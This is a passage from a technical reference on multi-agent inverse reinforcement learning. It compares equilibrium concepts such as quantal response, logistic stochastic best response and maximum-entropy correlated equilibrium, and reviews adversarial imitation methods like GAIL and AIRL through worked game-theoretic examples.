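A single agent who valued meeting would send both friends to the same café more than half the time. Since they meet no more often than chance, the single-agent objective gives $m = 0$. In the multi-agent objective, each friend faces a partner who is equally likely to be at either café. Both cafés are equally good for any value of $m$, so we cannot infer from the friends' behaviour whether they want to meet.

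The results differ because a single agent can correlate its actions. With $m = \ln 4$, a soft-optimal agent choosing for both friends would send them to café A together 40% of the time and to café B together 40% of the time. Two friends who randomise independently can't reproduce this pattern. If each responds softly to the other's policy, the only equilibrium is for both to choose each café with equal probability, so they meet half the time instead of 80% of the time. The single-agent analysis is therefore appropriate only if the friends can plan together.

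In longer games, the entropy terms differ as well. For independent policies, the entropy of the joint action is the sum of the individual entropies, so a single planner for the team would count everyone's. In the multi-agent objective, each agent's term includes only that agent's entropy, calculated with all the others following their expert policies. The captains of the two tugs, for example, can choose whether to pull while the barge is at sea but have only one action in port. If the second captain pulls half the time, every extra step at sea adds 0.69 to that captain's entropy before discounting. A planner for the team would count this as a reason to delay, but the first captain's term does not include it.

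A team can be equivalent to one agent under a different definition of equilibrium. Yu and colleagues consider agents who take turns responding noisily to one another's latest actions. They point out that if the agents share a reward, these responses all come from a single joint distribution. In a game with one decision, that distribution gives each joint action a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is the soft-optimal policy of a single agent. The two friends would then meet 80% of the time, because each has reacted to where the other actually went.

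### From the inferred reward back to a policy

Corollary 5 is about inferring rewards. To compare the whole procedure for one agent and for several, we also need the map from rewards back to policies. For a single agent, this map takes $r$ to the soft-optimal policy $\mathrm{RL}(r)$. Song and colleagues call the multi-agent version $\mathrm{MARL}(\mathbf r)$, and their paper contains three accounts of it that disagree when $N = 1$.

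They define it as the set of Nash equilibria with the highest causal entropy. With one agent, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, so at $N = 1$ the definition selects the most random optimal policy. If we infer a difference of 1.386 from the 80/20 expert and apply this definition, the two actions are not tied, so entropy does not affect the choice and the resulting policy is 100/0.

The formula they print is different:

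$$\min_{\pi,v}\; f_r(\pi,v) - H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(s)\ge q_i(s,a_i).$$

The multi-agent objective trades entropy against $f_r$, which measures how far the policies are from equilibrium. In a problem with one agent and one decision, the smallest allowed $v$ is the larger of the two rewards, and $f_r$ is the expected reward the agent gives up. Minimising the objective then means maximising expected reward plus entropy, which gives the soft-optimal 80/20 policy.

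The agreement breaks down if the agent faces the same choice forever with γ = 0.9. The function $f_r$ adds up one term for each state, so it counts the single state once. The discounted entropy counts every visit, for a total of 10. If $p$ is the probability of the first action, the formula maximises

$$1.386\,p + 10\,\big(-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)\big),$$

which gives a policy of 53/47, the same as an entropy weight of 10.

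The third account, in the proof of Theorem 6, describes the policies we get by solving the game with the inferred rewards. Each agent maximises its expected reward plus its own entropy while the others follow their expert policies. When $N = 1$, this is exactly $\mathrm{RL}(r)$. The proof omits β, which matters unless β = 1.

The formula is easy to repair for a single agent. We weight each state's term in $f_r$ by $D(s)$, the discounted time that π spends there. Because the flow in and out of each state balances, the sum simplifies to

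$$\sum_s D(s)\Big(v(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(s,a)]\Big) = \sum_s\eta(s)\,v(s) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

With one agent, the constraints require $v(s)$ to be at least the optimal value of state $s$, so the smallest possible first term on the right doesn't depend on π. Minimising the repaired formula is therefore the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi)$. With several agents, the smallest allowed $v_i$ depends on the other agents' policies. Minimising the repaired formula then trades off the agents' total gain from deviating against entropy, which in general is not the same as each agent responding softly to the others.

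Part of the confusion comes from the description of the single-agent case. In the preprint, Song and colleagues say that adding entropy to a reward scaled by any positive value selects the most random of the optimal policies. That is true only in the limit as the scale grows without bound, the limit Müller and Cayci analyse. In the conference version, Song and colleagues drop the remark about scaling but still describe the result as the policy with both the highest reward and the highest entropy. Often no such policy exists. For the reward inferred from the 80/20 expert, for example, the 100/0 policy has the highest reward and the 50/50 policy has the highest entropy.

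Combining the most random Nash equilibrium with inference at β = 0 would not help, because the 80/20 expert then implies equal rewards, and the most random optimal policy for those rewards is 50/50. Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that Nash equilibrium is incompatible with maximum entropy reinforcement learning, because it assumes that agents never take suboptimal actions.

The corresponding map from rewards to policies gives a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent is soft-optimal against the others with the same β as in the inference. When $N = 1$, there are no other agents, so the equilibrium is the soft-optimal policy. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* uses this kind of equilibrium for two players with opposite rewards. If the second player has only one action, the first player's equilibrium policy is likewise the soft-optimal one.

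Yu and colleagues also define logistic quantal response equilibrium so that each action's probability depends on the expected reward that follows it, without the entropy of later actions, so the name alone does not identify the right equilibrium. Leaving out that entropy makes no difference in a single decision, which has no later actions, but it changes the results for the captain at sea, who can still choose again after drifting. The table compares the maps for one agent with an entropy weight of 1.

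| Map from reward to policy | 80/20 reward, one decision | 80/20 reward, repeated, γ = 0.9 | Captain steers, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most random Nash equilibrium | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100% |
| Printed formula for MARL | 80/20 | 53/47 | 45% |
| Quantal response without later entropy | 80/20 | 80/20 | 62% |
| Soft-optimal against the others | 80/20 | 80/20 | 52% |

Only the last row agrees with $\mathrm{RL}(r)$ in all three problems. A test on one-decision games would not have distinguished it from the two rows above.

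If we use this map at $N = 1$ with any positive β, inferring a reward and then optimising it gives

$$\arg\min_\pi\; -\beta H(\pi) + \psi^*\big(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi\big).$$

This is Ho and Ermon's proposition with a weight on the entropy, and it is also the formula in Theorem 6 for a single agent. It agrees with the earlier table. The penalty $0.05\,r_1^2$ has the conjugate $5x^2$, so we minimise $-10\,H(\pi) + 5\,(0.8-\pi(a_1))^2$, which gives the 56/44 policy found there for β = 10.

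### Why the practical algorithm reduces to something else

Song and colleagues derive their practical algorithm at β = 0, while the corollary requires β = 1. The algorithm trains a discriminator for each agent to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. With one agent, it becomes Ho and Ermon's adversarial algorithm without an entropy term, which minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, a measure of the difference between the two occupancy measures. If we instead use the same regulariser in the single-agent problem from the corollary, and then compute the soft-optimal policy, we minimise

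$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E}) - H(\pi).$$

For a single decision by the 80/20 expert, the practical algorithm's objective has its minimum at 80/20. The corollary's objective has its minimum at about 61/39, because the learner gives up some accuracy to be more random. Both are legitimate single-agent methods. The paper correctly says that its procedure generalises Ho and Ermon's algorithm and that its objective generalises single-agent IRL, but the two claims refer to different entropy weights.

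The reason for dropping the entropy applies only when there are several agents. The theory compares each learner with its expert while the other agents follow their expert policies. Those policies are not available during training, so the algorithm has all the learners act together. The other agents' policies affect which states agent $i$ visits, and therefore the entropy of agent $i$'s policy. Song and colleagues avoid this mismatch by setting β to zero, and they note that the mismatch would not arise with a single agent. With $N = 1$, we could therefore put the entropy back and recover the method in the corollary.

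At β = 0, we also lose the guarantee that optimising the inferred reward gives the learner's policy. Ho and Ermon's proof needs the strict convexity that the entropy provides. Without it, the divergence still has a unique minimum at the expert's policy, but the reward there is constant, because the best discriminator cannot distinguish the learner from the expert. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so the algorithm can imitate the expert perfectly without learning a reward that explains the expert's choices.

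The missing entropy term may matter little for imitation. Ho and Ermon include an adjustable entropy weight in their algorithm but set it to zero on eight of their nine control tasks. The exception was Reacher, a simulated robot arm. With four recorded trajectories, a weight of 0.001 improved the average score on Reacher from −67 to −32, while the expert scored −4. With eleven trajectories, the average score was −6.1 without the entropy term and −6.6 with it.

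## Equilibria in which every agent is entropy-regularised

Yu and colleagues object that Nash equilibrium, unlike maximum causal entropy IRL, does not allow for mistakes. They argue that methods based on Nash equilibrium may fail on experts who are irrational or have limited computing power.

A matching game illustrates the objection. Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and each earns 3 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that both choose A 93% of the time. Then A is worth 2.79 to each player and B only 0.21, so choosing B 7% of the time is not a best response. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium has to reject the true reward. If matching is the only thing that can earn a reward, the only value that fits is zero. (This game and the other worked examples in this section are original to this reference, unless a source is named.)

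The objection applies more to Song and colleagues' derivation of their objective than to the objective itself. With a positive β and no regulariser, an exact fit makes each expert soft-optimal against the others, so the inference already assumes a quantal response equilibrium. The remaining question is whether that equilibrium determines the players' behaviour.

### Quantal response equilibrium

A quantal response equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which each agent responds softly to the others:

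$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_i(s,a_i)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(Q_i(s,a_i')/\beta\big)} \quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

where $Q_i$ is an average over the other agents' actions under their own policies. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the concept for games with one decision and proved that an equilibrium always exists. With one agent, the formula gives the soft-optimal policy only if $Q_i$ includes the entropy of later choices.

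The original version for longer games leaves that entropy out. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) treats each decision as if a separate agent made it, and its predictions contradict the invariance principle that two equivalent descriptions of a game should lead to the same play. With the three equally good routes from earlier, for example, the predicted probabilities depend on whether the traveller picks a route in one stage or two.

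A single soft-optimal agent has exactly one policy for each reward, but this no longer holds for several. In the matching game, if the partner chooses A with probability $q$, then A is worth $3(2q-1)$ more than B. With β = 1, an equilibrium in which both choose A with probability $p$ must satisfy

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 3(2p-1).$$

This equation has three solutions, at about 7%, 50% and 93%, and there are no equilibria in which the two players differ. At 93% the players match 87% of the time and earn 2.61 each. At 50% they match half the time and earn 1.5 each. Even if we infer the reward of 3 exactly, we don't know which equilibrium to expect.

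Soft value iteration gave a unique answer because discounting shrinks any difference between two guesses, but here the players' responses to each other can enlarge a difference. For a matching reward of $m$, a small change in the partner's probability of choosing A changes the player's own probability by up to $m/(2\beta)$ times as much. With $m = 3$ and β = 1, the factor is 1.5 near the 50% equilibrium, so a player who expects 51% responds with slightly more than 51%, and repeated responses climb to 93%. If β is at least 1.5, only the 50% equilibrium remains. *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents* (2020) gives conditions for uniqueness in Markov games, where the agents' soft value equations are coupled in the same way.

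One way to choose among the equilibria is to start from a very large β, where everyone chooses almost uniformly, and follow the equilibrium as β falls. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games this leads to a single Nash equilibrium. The matching game is an exception because its perfect symmetry keeps the path at 50%. If the reward for matching on A were 3.1 instead of 3, the path would lead to both players choosing A. This rule is convenient, but pairs who have settled on B for historical reasons will not follow it.

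The Nash equilibrium at the end of the path need not be uniform over the best actions, although *EvoQRE* (2026), which uses the concept to simulate traffic, describes the limit that way. Suppose player 1 earns 9 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, while player 2 earns 1 when their choices differ and nothing otherwise. At the only Nash equilibrium, player 2 chooses A 10% of the time, although both actions are equally good for them. Soft responses approach this 10/90 split because the difference in value between player 2's actions shrinks as fast as β does.

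### How much a good fit means

Economists have fitted quantal response equilibria to many laboratory games, often very closely. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a close fit may mean very little. In the general form of the model, each player adds a random shock to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. If we can choose the distribution of the shocks, the model can fit any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, in any one-shot game, even if the shocks must be independent and average zero.

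Their construction also works for a single agent. Suppose the first of two actions is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The first action's shock is 1.5 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2, which averages zero, and the second has no shock. This agent takes the worse action 80% of the time. Under the soft-optimal model, the same 80/20 split implies that the first action is better by 1.386β. The conclusion that more frequent actions are better therefore comes from the assumed distribution of shocks, and no amount of choice data alone can confirm it.

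Laboratory experimenters know the payoffs, so the exponential form with a single β can fail to fit. In inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards are also unknown. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, we can find a reward that fits it, so a good fit is evidence for the model only if we restrict the rewards.

There are two ways to fit the model when the payoffs are known. The equilibrium approach searches only among exact equilibria. The empirical payoff approach takes the observed frequencies of the other players' actions as fixed and fits each player's soft response to them. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that the empirical payoff approach turns a game with $n$ players into $n$ separate decision problems. Song and colleagues' objective likewise holds the other experts' policies fixed.

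The two approaches can give quite different answers. Suppose player 1 chooses A 80% of the time in the matching game, player 2 chooses it 60% of the time, and we estimate a single β for both.

| Approach | Estimated β | Player 1 chooses A | Player 2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | – | 80% | 60% |
| Exact equilibrium | 1.42 | 70% | 70% |
| Empirical payoffs | 2.40 | 56% | 68% |

The empirical approach even reverses which player chooses A more often. Player 2's partner is usually at A, which gives player 2 a strong reason to choose A, while player 1 has less reason to do so. The fitted policies are not an equilibrium, because each is a response to the partner's observed behaviour rather than to the partner's fitted policy. Bland and Turocy find systematic differences of this kind and warn that the empirical approach can badly misrepresent how well the full model fits, especially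 in games whose equilibria involve randomising.

The empirical approach has the advantage of a unique solution. Bland and Turocy also prove that the fitted players earn the same total payoff against the observed opponents as the real players did. This is feature matching with payoff as the only feature and 1/β as its weight. In Song and colleagues' objective, the two approaches agree if the rewards are flexible enough to fit every expert exactly, because each expert is then responding to policies that the model reproduces. The approaches can differ when a regulariser or a restricted set of rewards prevents an exact fit.

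### Resampling one action at a time

Yu and colleagues avoid the multiple equilibria by having each agent respond to the others' actual actions instead of their average behaviour. They call the result a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a game with one decision, the definition works as follows.

1. Give every agent an arbitrary action.
2. Take the agents in a fixed order. Discard agent $i$'s action and draw a new one with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\, r_i(a_i, a_{-i}))$, where $a_{-i}$ is the list of the others' current actions and λ = 1/β.
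3. Repeat the second step indefinitely. The long-run frequencies of the joint actions are the equilibrium.

For longer games, the procedure works backwards from the last time step, as soft value iteration does, and uses action values in place of rewards.

In the matching game with λ = 1, a player whose partner is currently at A chooses A with probability $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 95.3%. In the long run, each of the two matches has probability 0.476 and each of the two mismatches 0.024. These probabilities don't depend on the starting actions, so the game has one equilibrium instead of three.

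However, the players' actions are now correlated. Each player chooses A half the time overall, and two independent players who did so would match only half the time. To match 95% of the time, they need to see each other's choices or share a signal. Yu and colleagues allow policies that need such signals, but this is a strong assumption for agents who act at the same time.

The order of the updates can also matter, though not for agents who share a reward in a one-shot game, where the procedure is Gibbs sampling, a standard sampling method. If the agents' interests conflict, there may be no joint distribution that fits all their responses. Suppose player 1 earns 3 for matching and player 2 earns 3 for not matching. If player 2 always moves last, the pair mismatches 95% of the time at the end of each round. If player 1 moves last, the pair matches 95% of the time, and if we pick the player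 to update at random, it matches half the time. In the game's only quantal response equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that responses may be incompatible in this sense, but cite results that the inconsistency is small when the responses are learned from a large data set. This defence works when all the responses are estimates from one joint distribution, but not when the rewards themselves cause the conflict. In longer games, the responses may be incompatible even if the agents share a reward, because each agent's action values include only its own later entropy, which can differ between agents.

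With one agent, the procedure draws an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda Q)$. This is the soft-optimal policy for a finite horizon without discounting only when λ = 1, because the printed definition gives later entropy a weight of 1 when it should be 1/λ. For example, if all rewards are zero and the agent can either stop or go on to a final choice between two actions, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 2 goes on 67% of the time, but the definition gives 80%. Yu and colleagues set λ = 1 in the rest of their paper, so their method is not affected.

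### Estimating rewards from one agent's response to the rest

To infer rewards by maximum likelihood, we would need the probability of each observed joint action, and the resampling procedure generally gives no formula for it. Yu and colleagues use the pseudolikelihood instead, a substitute that Besag proposed in 1975. It multiplies together the probability of each agent's action given what the others did:

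$$\prod_{i=1}^N \pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i}, s).$$

Each factor of the pseudolikelihood is an ordinary soft choice, so it is easy to compute. With one agent there is only one factor, and the pseudolikelihood is the ordinary likelihood. Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, maximising the pseudolikelihood leads to the same rewards as maximising the full likelihood.

In the matching game, if the reward $m$ for matching is the only unknown, its estimate is the log odds of a match. The next table compares this estimate with the one we get by assuming each player responds to the other's average behaviour. The true reward is 3 in every row.

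| How the players actually behave | Chance of a match | $m$ from pseudolikelihood | $m$ from average behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling equilibrium | 95% | 3 | Any value fits |
| Quantal response, both choose A 93% of the time | 87% | 1.89 | 3 |
| Quantal response, both choose A 50% of the time | 50% | 0 | Any value fits |

Each method recovers the reward only from players who behave as it assumes, and even then the average-behaviour method gives no information about the reward when both players are at 50%. If we let the reward depend on both actions in any way, the pseudolikelihood estimate is even less accurate in the second row. Because the two players choose independently, neither appears to respond to the other, so the method estimates that each prefers A by 2.58 and places no value on matching.

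The same reasoning removes the ambiguity in the café game, where we could not tell whether friend 1 liked café A or wanted company. Since friend 1 goes to A 80% of the time wherever friend 2 is, the pseudolikelihood implies that friend 1 likes the café. This conclusion is justified if and only if friend 1 knew where friend 2 was going. So the choice between the two kinds of equilibrium should depend on what the experts could observe when they acted.

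Conflicting interests can lead to wrong reward estimates here too. In the game where player 1 wants to match and player 2, who moves last, wants to mismatch, the recorded pairs mismatch 95% of the time. The pseudolikelihood then gives player 1 a reward of −3 for matching, when the true reward is positive.

### Correlated equilibrium

If the players can share a signal, we may prefer to model it explicitly with correlated equilibrium, as with the tug captains who follow a shared coin toss. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device such as a traffic light draws a joint action and shows each agent only its own part. No agent can expect to gain by disobeying, given what it can infer about the others from its own instruction.

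*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken. A driver who stays on course while the other swerves gets 4, and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 3 each, and if both stay they crash and get 0. Drawing all four outcomes with equal probability is a correlated equilibrium, because a driver expects 2 from either action, whichever one they are told to take. Another correlated equilibrium draws only the three outcomes without a crash. Its expected payoff is higher, but a forecaster who relied on it would give a crash zero probability and have an infinite log loss if one happened.

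Ziebart and colleagues propose forecasting the agents' behaviour with the correlated equilibrium that has the highest causal entropy. They prove that it has the smallest worst-case log loss of any forecast if the agents are playing some correlated equilibrium of a known game. This extends the forecasting guarantee for a single agent, where the constraints require feature totals to match. Here the constraints are inequalities that prevent any agent from gaining by disobeying its recommended actions.

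They tested it on 100 random games per setting, using each of seven kinds of correlated equilibrium to predict the others. With four agents who had two actions each, a uniform guess among the 16 joint actions has a log loss of 4 bits. The maximum entropy equilibrium averaged 3.48 bits. The other six all exceeded 4 bits, even without counting the outcomes to which some of them gave zero probability.

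In the journal version of their paper, Ziebart and colleagues present this method and single-agent IRL as two applications of one principle, but this method does not reduce to single-agent IRL when there is only one agent. The condition that an agent gains nothing from disobeying then requires exact optimality, so the result is the most random optimal policy rather than the soft-optimal one. Yu and colleagues' objection therefore applies to correlated equilibrium as much as to Nash equilibrium.

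| Equilibrium | Chance of a match when matching earns 3 | Policy with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% or 50% | Any optimal policy |
| Quantal response, β = 1 | 87% or 50% | Soft-optimal, if later entropy counts |
| Logistic stochastic best response, λ = 1 | 95% | Soft-optimal |
| Maximum causal entropy correlated | 50% | Most random optimal policy |

### The inverse equilibrium problem

The 2011 method needs to know the rewards. Waugh and colleagues dealt with unknown rewards by asking for a prediction that is at least as close to equilibrium as the observed behaviour, whatever the players want. They assume that each player's reward in a one-shot game is a weighted sum of known features, with the same unknown weights $w$ for everyone. The regret of a joint distribution σ under $w$ is the most that any player could gain, on average, by a fixed kind of deviation, such as always replacing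 one action with another. The prediction $\hat\sigma$ must satisfy

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\sigma\mid w) \le \text{Regret}(\sigma\mid w)\quad\text{for every } w.$$

The condition must be checked for infinitely many weights, and in this form the problem is not convex. Waugh and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints, which require the feature changes from each deviation under the prediction to be a weighted average of those from the deviations under the observed behaviour. They then choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints.

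The guarantee holds even if nobody finds the true weights. If no player could gain more than ε by any deviation from the observed behaviour, no player can gain more than ε by any deviation from the prediction. A version that considers only switches from one action to another takes less computation, but its bound is ε times the largest number of actions any player has. In a two-player game with a constant total payoff, the players can act independently according to the prediction and remain within 2ε of a Nash equilibrium.

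The result with one agent is more encouraging than for the 2011 method. Suppose a deviation replaces the agent's action with some fixed action. Moving from the observed to the predicted behaviour then shifts all the feature changes by the same amount. The constraints require the shifted changes to stay inside the region spanned by the original ones, and because that region is bounded, the shift must be zero. The predicted feature totals therefore equal the observed ones. The problem becomes maximum entropy with matched features, which is single-agent maximum causal entropy IRL for one decision. For the 80/20 expert, the method predicts 80/20.

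With several players, low regret does not guarantee similar payoffs, because a game can have many correlated equilibria with very different total payoffs. Waugh and colleagues suggest also matching each player's feature totals when payoffs matter. Their method is better suited to prediction than to explaining motives, because its multipliers form a separate list of weights for each deviation, and these lists do not in general combine into a single reward function.

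### Zero-sum games

A two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, has exactly one quantal response equilibrium, because with entropy terms the problem is concave for the player who maximises and convex for the player who minimises. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* uses this uniqueness to infer payoffs, assuming that the entropy weight is known and that the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features.

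Taking logarithms of the equilibrium conditions gives linear equations in the weights. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $m + n - 2$ equations, and they determine the weights if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank $d$. If the second player has only one action, $m - 1$ equations remain, the same equations as for a single soft-optimal decision.

A penalty kick shows how this works. The kicker earns $\theta_L$ for scoring on the left, $\theta_R$ for scoring on the right and nothing if the goalkeeper dives the correct way. The goalkeeper loses whatever the kicker gains. With β = 1, suppose that the kicker shoots left 51.1% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 73.9% of the time. Then

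$$0.261\,\theta_L - 0.739\,\theta_R = 0.043, \qquad 0.511\,\theta_L - 0.489\,\theta_R = 1.043.$$

The first equation comes from the kicker's behaviour and the second from the goalkeeper's. Together they give $\theta_L = 3$ and $\theta_R = 1$. The kicker's choices are almost even, so most of the evidence that the left side is more valuable comes from the goalkeeper, who guards it. Song and colleagues' objective would combine the two players' behaviour in this way only if its regulariser forced their rewards to be opposite.

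The method cannot determine the weights when the two sides are equally valuable. Both players then choose each side half the time, both equations reduce to $\theta_L = \theta_R$, and we cannot tell whether a goal is worth a great deal or nothing. In such cases the paper's estimator returns a set of weights that fit, and the distance between the estimated set and the true one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ observed plays. When the weights are uniquely determined, the squared error in the payoffs shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ and grows with $m^2 + n^2$.

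The extension to Markov games applies the same equations to the action values in each state, then subtracts the expected value of the next state to get the reward. It assumes that rewards, transitions and action values are linear in known features. This assumption has to remove the ambiguity that potential shaping leaves in the reward for a single agent. The equations compare actions within a state, so a feature that depends only on the state drops out and its weight remains unknown.

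### When the entropy weight is unknown

We rarely know how noisy the experts are. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, try to estimate the entropy weight together with the payoffs in the same class of games. This is difficult for the same reason as with a single agent, because careful players with little at stake behave exactly like careless players with a lot at stake.

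Virk and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the vector of payoff weights has a known norm, usually 1. They prove that the weights and β are then unique if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not all choose uniformly. Their estimator finds the ratio by least squares, then uses the assumed norm to separate the weights from β. Its errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

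For the penalty kick, the ratio is (3, 1). With a length of 1, the method returns weights of (0.95, 0.32) and β = 0.32, although we generated the behaviour with weights of (3, 1) and β = 1. Virk and colleagues show that a wrong length multiplies β and all the weights by the same factor, so the relative importance of the features is still correct. The procedure is therefore useful for finding relative weights, but its estimate of β depends on an assumption about units that we cannot test from the behaviour. In a laboratory game with known cash payoffs, the units are fixed and we can estimate β from the choices.

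Both papers also give the two players the same entropy weight. The penalty kick has two equations, just enough to determine two ratios. If the goalkeeper could be noisier than the kicker, there would be a third unknown ratio, and the same data would fit a range of relative values for the two sides.

### A population in place of N agents

Modelling how each of thousands of agents responds to every other is impractical. A mean-field game replaces the others with a population distribution μ, the share of agents in each state. Each agent is too small to affect μ. At an equilibrium, the policy is optimal given μ, and μ stays the same when everyone follows the policy. For example, each driver chooses a route given the level of traffic, and all the drivers' choices together produce that traffic.

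In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) adapt the maximum causal entropy method to this setting. They fix the population at the experts' distribution $\mu_E$ and look for the most random policy that matches the experts' average features and keeps $\mu_E$ unchanged. With everyone else fixed, this is a single-agent problem, as in Song and colleagues' objective.

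For linear rewards, they obtain a convex problem that gradient descent can solve with a constant step size. For a more flexible class of rewards, they prove that a likelihood ascent method converges. Because they use the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, they cannot rely on discounting to make the soft value equations converge. They restore convergence by modifying the transition rule, assuming that every policy settles into stable long-run behaviour. They also assume that $\mu_E$ and the experts' average features are known exactly. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies were close to the experts'.

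Yu and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the experts' equilibrium is defined by exact optimality while the recovered policy is soft-optimal. Even without interaction, when μ affects neither rewards nor transitions, the method differs slightly from the single-agent one because the learner must still reproduce the experts' distribution over states, which ordinary feature matching does not require. The multipliers for this extra constraint act like an additional reward that depends only on the state. The recovered policy is soft-optimal for the sum of the feature reward and this additional reward, so the feature weights alone may not reproduce the policy.

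## Adversarial algorithms for one agent and for several

Most of the methods so far need a new policy or equilibrium for every candidate reward. For a simulated robot with many joints, that means training a policy by trial and error each time. Ho and Ermon describe the classic algorithms as a form of dual ascent, which solves the policy problem completely for a fixed reward, adjusts the reward and solves the problem again. This is efficient when the policy problem is easy, but here solving it requires reinforcement learning. Even the 80/20 example took about 20 updates, so with one training run per update, the amount of computation grows quickly.

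Adversarial algorithms instead improve the policy and the reward together, in small alternating steps. (The worked examples and error estimates in this section are original to this reference, unless a source is named.)

### A regulariser that trains a classifier

By Proposition 3.2, the learner's final policy minimises $-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)$, so we can look for the policy directly if we can estimate $\psi^*$ from samples. Ho and Ermon chose ψ for this purpose. In terms of rewards, their regulariser is

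$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[r - \log(1-e^{-r})\big]\quad\text{if } r(s,a)>0 \text{ everywhere},$$

and infinite otherwise. It allows any positive reward, and because it is an average over the expert's own behaviour, it adapts to the recordings. When we substitute it into the definition of the conjugate, the terms $\rho_{\pi_E}r$ cancel and leave

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi) = \sup_{r>0}\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big).$$

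Now write $D(s,a) = 1-e^{-r(s,a)}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

$$\max_D\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

This is the standard score for a classifier, called the discriminator, that distinguishes the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. The learner's reward is $r = -\log(1-D)$, which is high for behaviour that looks like the expert's.

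The papers use different conventions for signs and for $D$. Ho and Ermon work with costs, and their $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the learner. Song and colleagues use the probability that it came from the expert when they introduce the single-agent method, but the probability that it came from the learner in their own training objective. Their formula for the regulariser also combines positive rewards with an expression meant for negative costs, so it takes the logarithm of a negative number. From here on, $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the expert.

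The best possible discriminator is $D = \rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$. The table shows what it gives when the 80/20 expert makes a single decision.

| Learner's policy | $D$, first action | $D$, second action | Reward, first action | Reward, second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 70/30 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 80/20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
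| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The rewards push the learner towards the expert whether it takes the first action too often or too rarely. But when the learner picks each action half the time, the first action earns more, so a policy trained fully on that reward would always take it and overshoot the expert. The algorithm must therefore change the policy only a little before it updates the reward.

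### The GAIL training loop

Ho and Ermon named their algorithm generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) after generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that tries to tell its images from real ones. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Let the current policy act in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that $D$ rises on the expert's state-action pairs and falls on the learner's.
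3. Use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward and improve the policy by one step, then return to step 1.

For step 3 they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The policy and the discriminator both learn from samples, so neither requires a formula for the transition probabilities.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, with experts they trained on the true costs. On most of the simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recordings of the expert. On the humanoid, the hardest task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning did better on the Reacher arm, where it needed fewer recordings.

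GAIL uses few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as many interactions as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true cost. The whole procedure therefore takes roughly one training run, whereas the classic algorithms need one for every update of the reward.

### How the reward disappears, and how to get it back

Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can no longer distinguish them and outputs $D = 0.5$ everywhere. The reward is then constant at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the value of $r$ that minimizes the penalty $r - \log(1-e^{-r})$.

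Stopping training earlier does not solve the problem, because the discriminator's reward depends on the learner's current mistakes. For the 90/10 learner in the table, the reward is higher for the second action, although the expert prefers the first.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by giving the discriminator a fixed structure:

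$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

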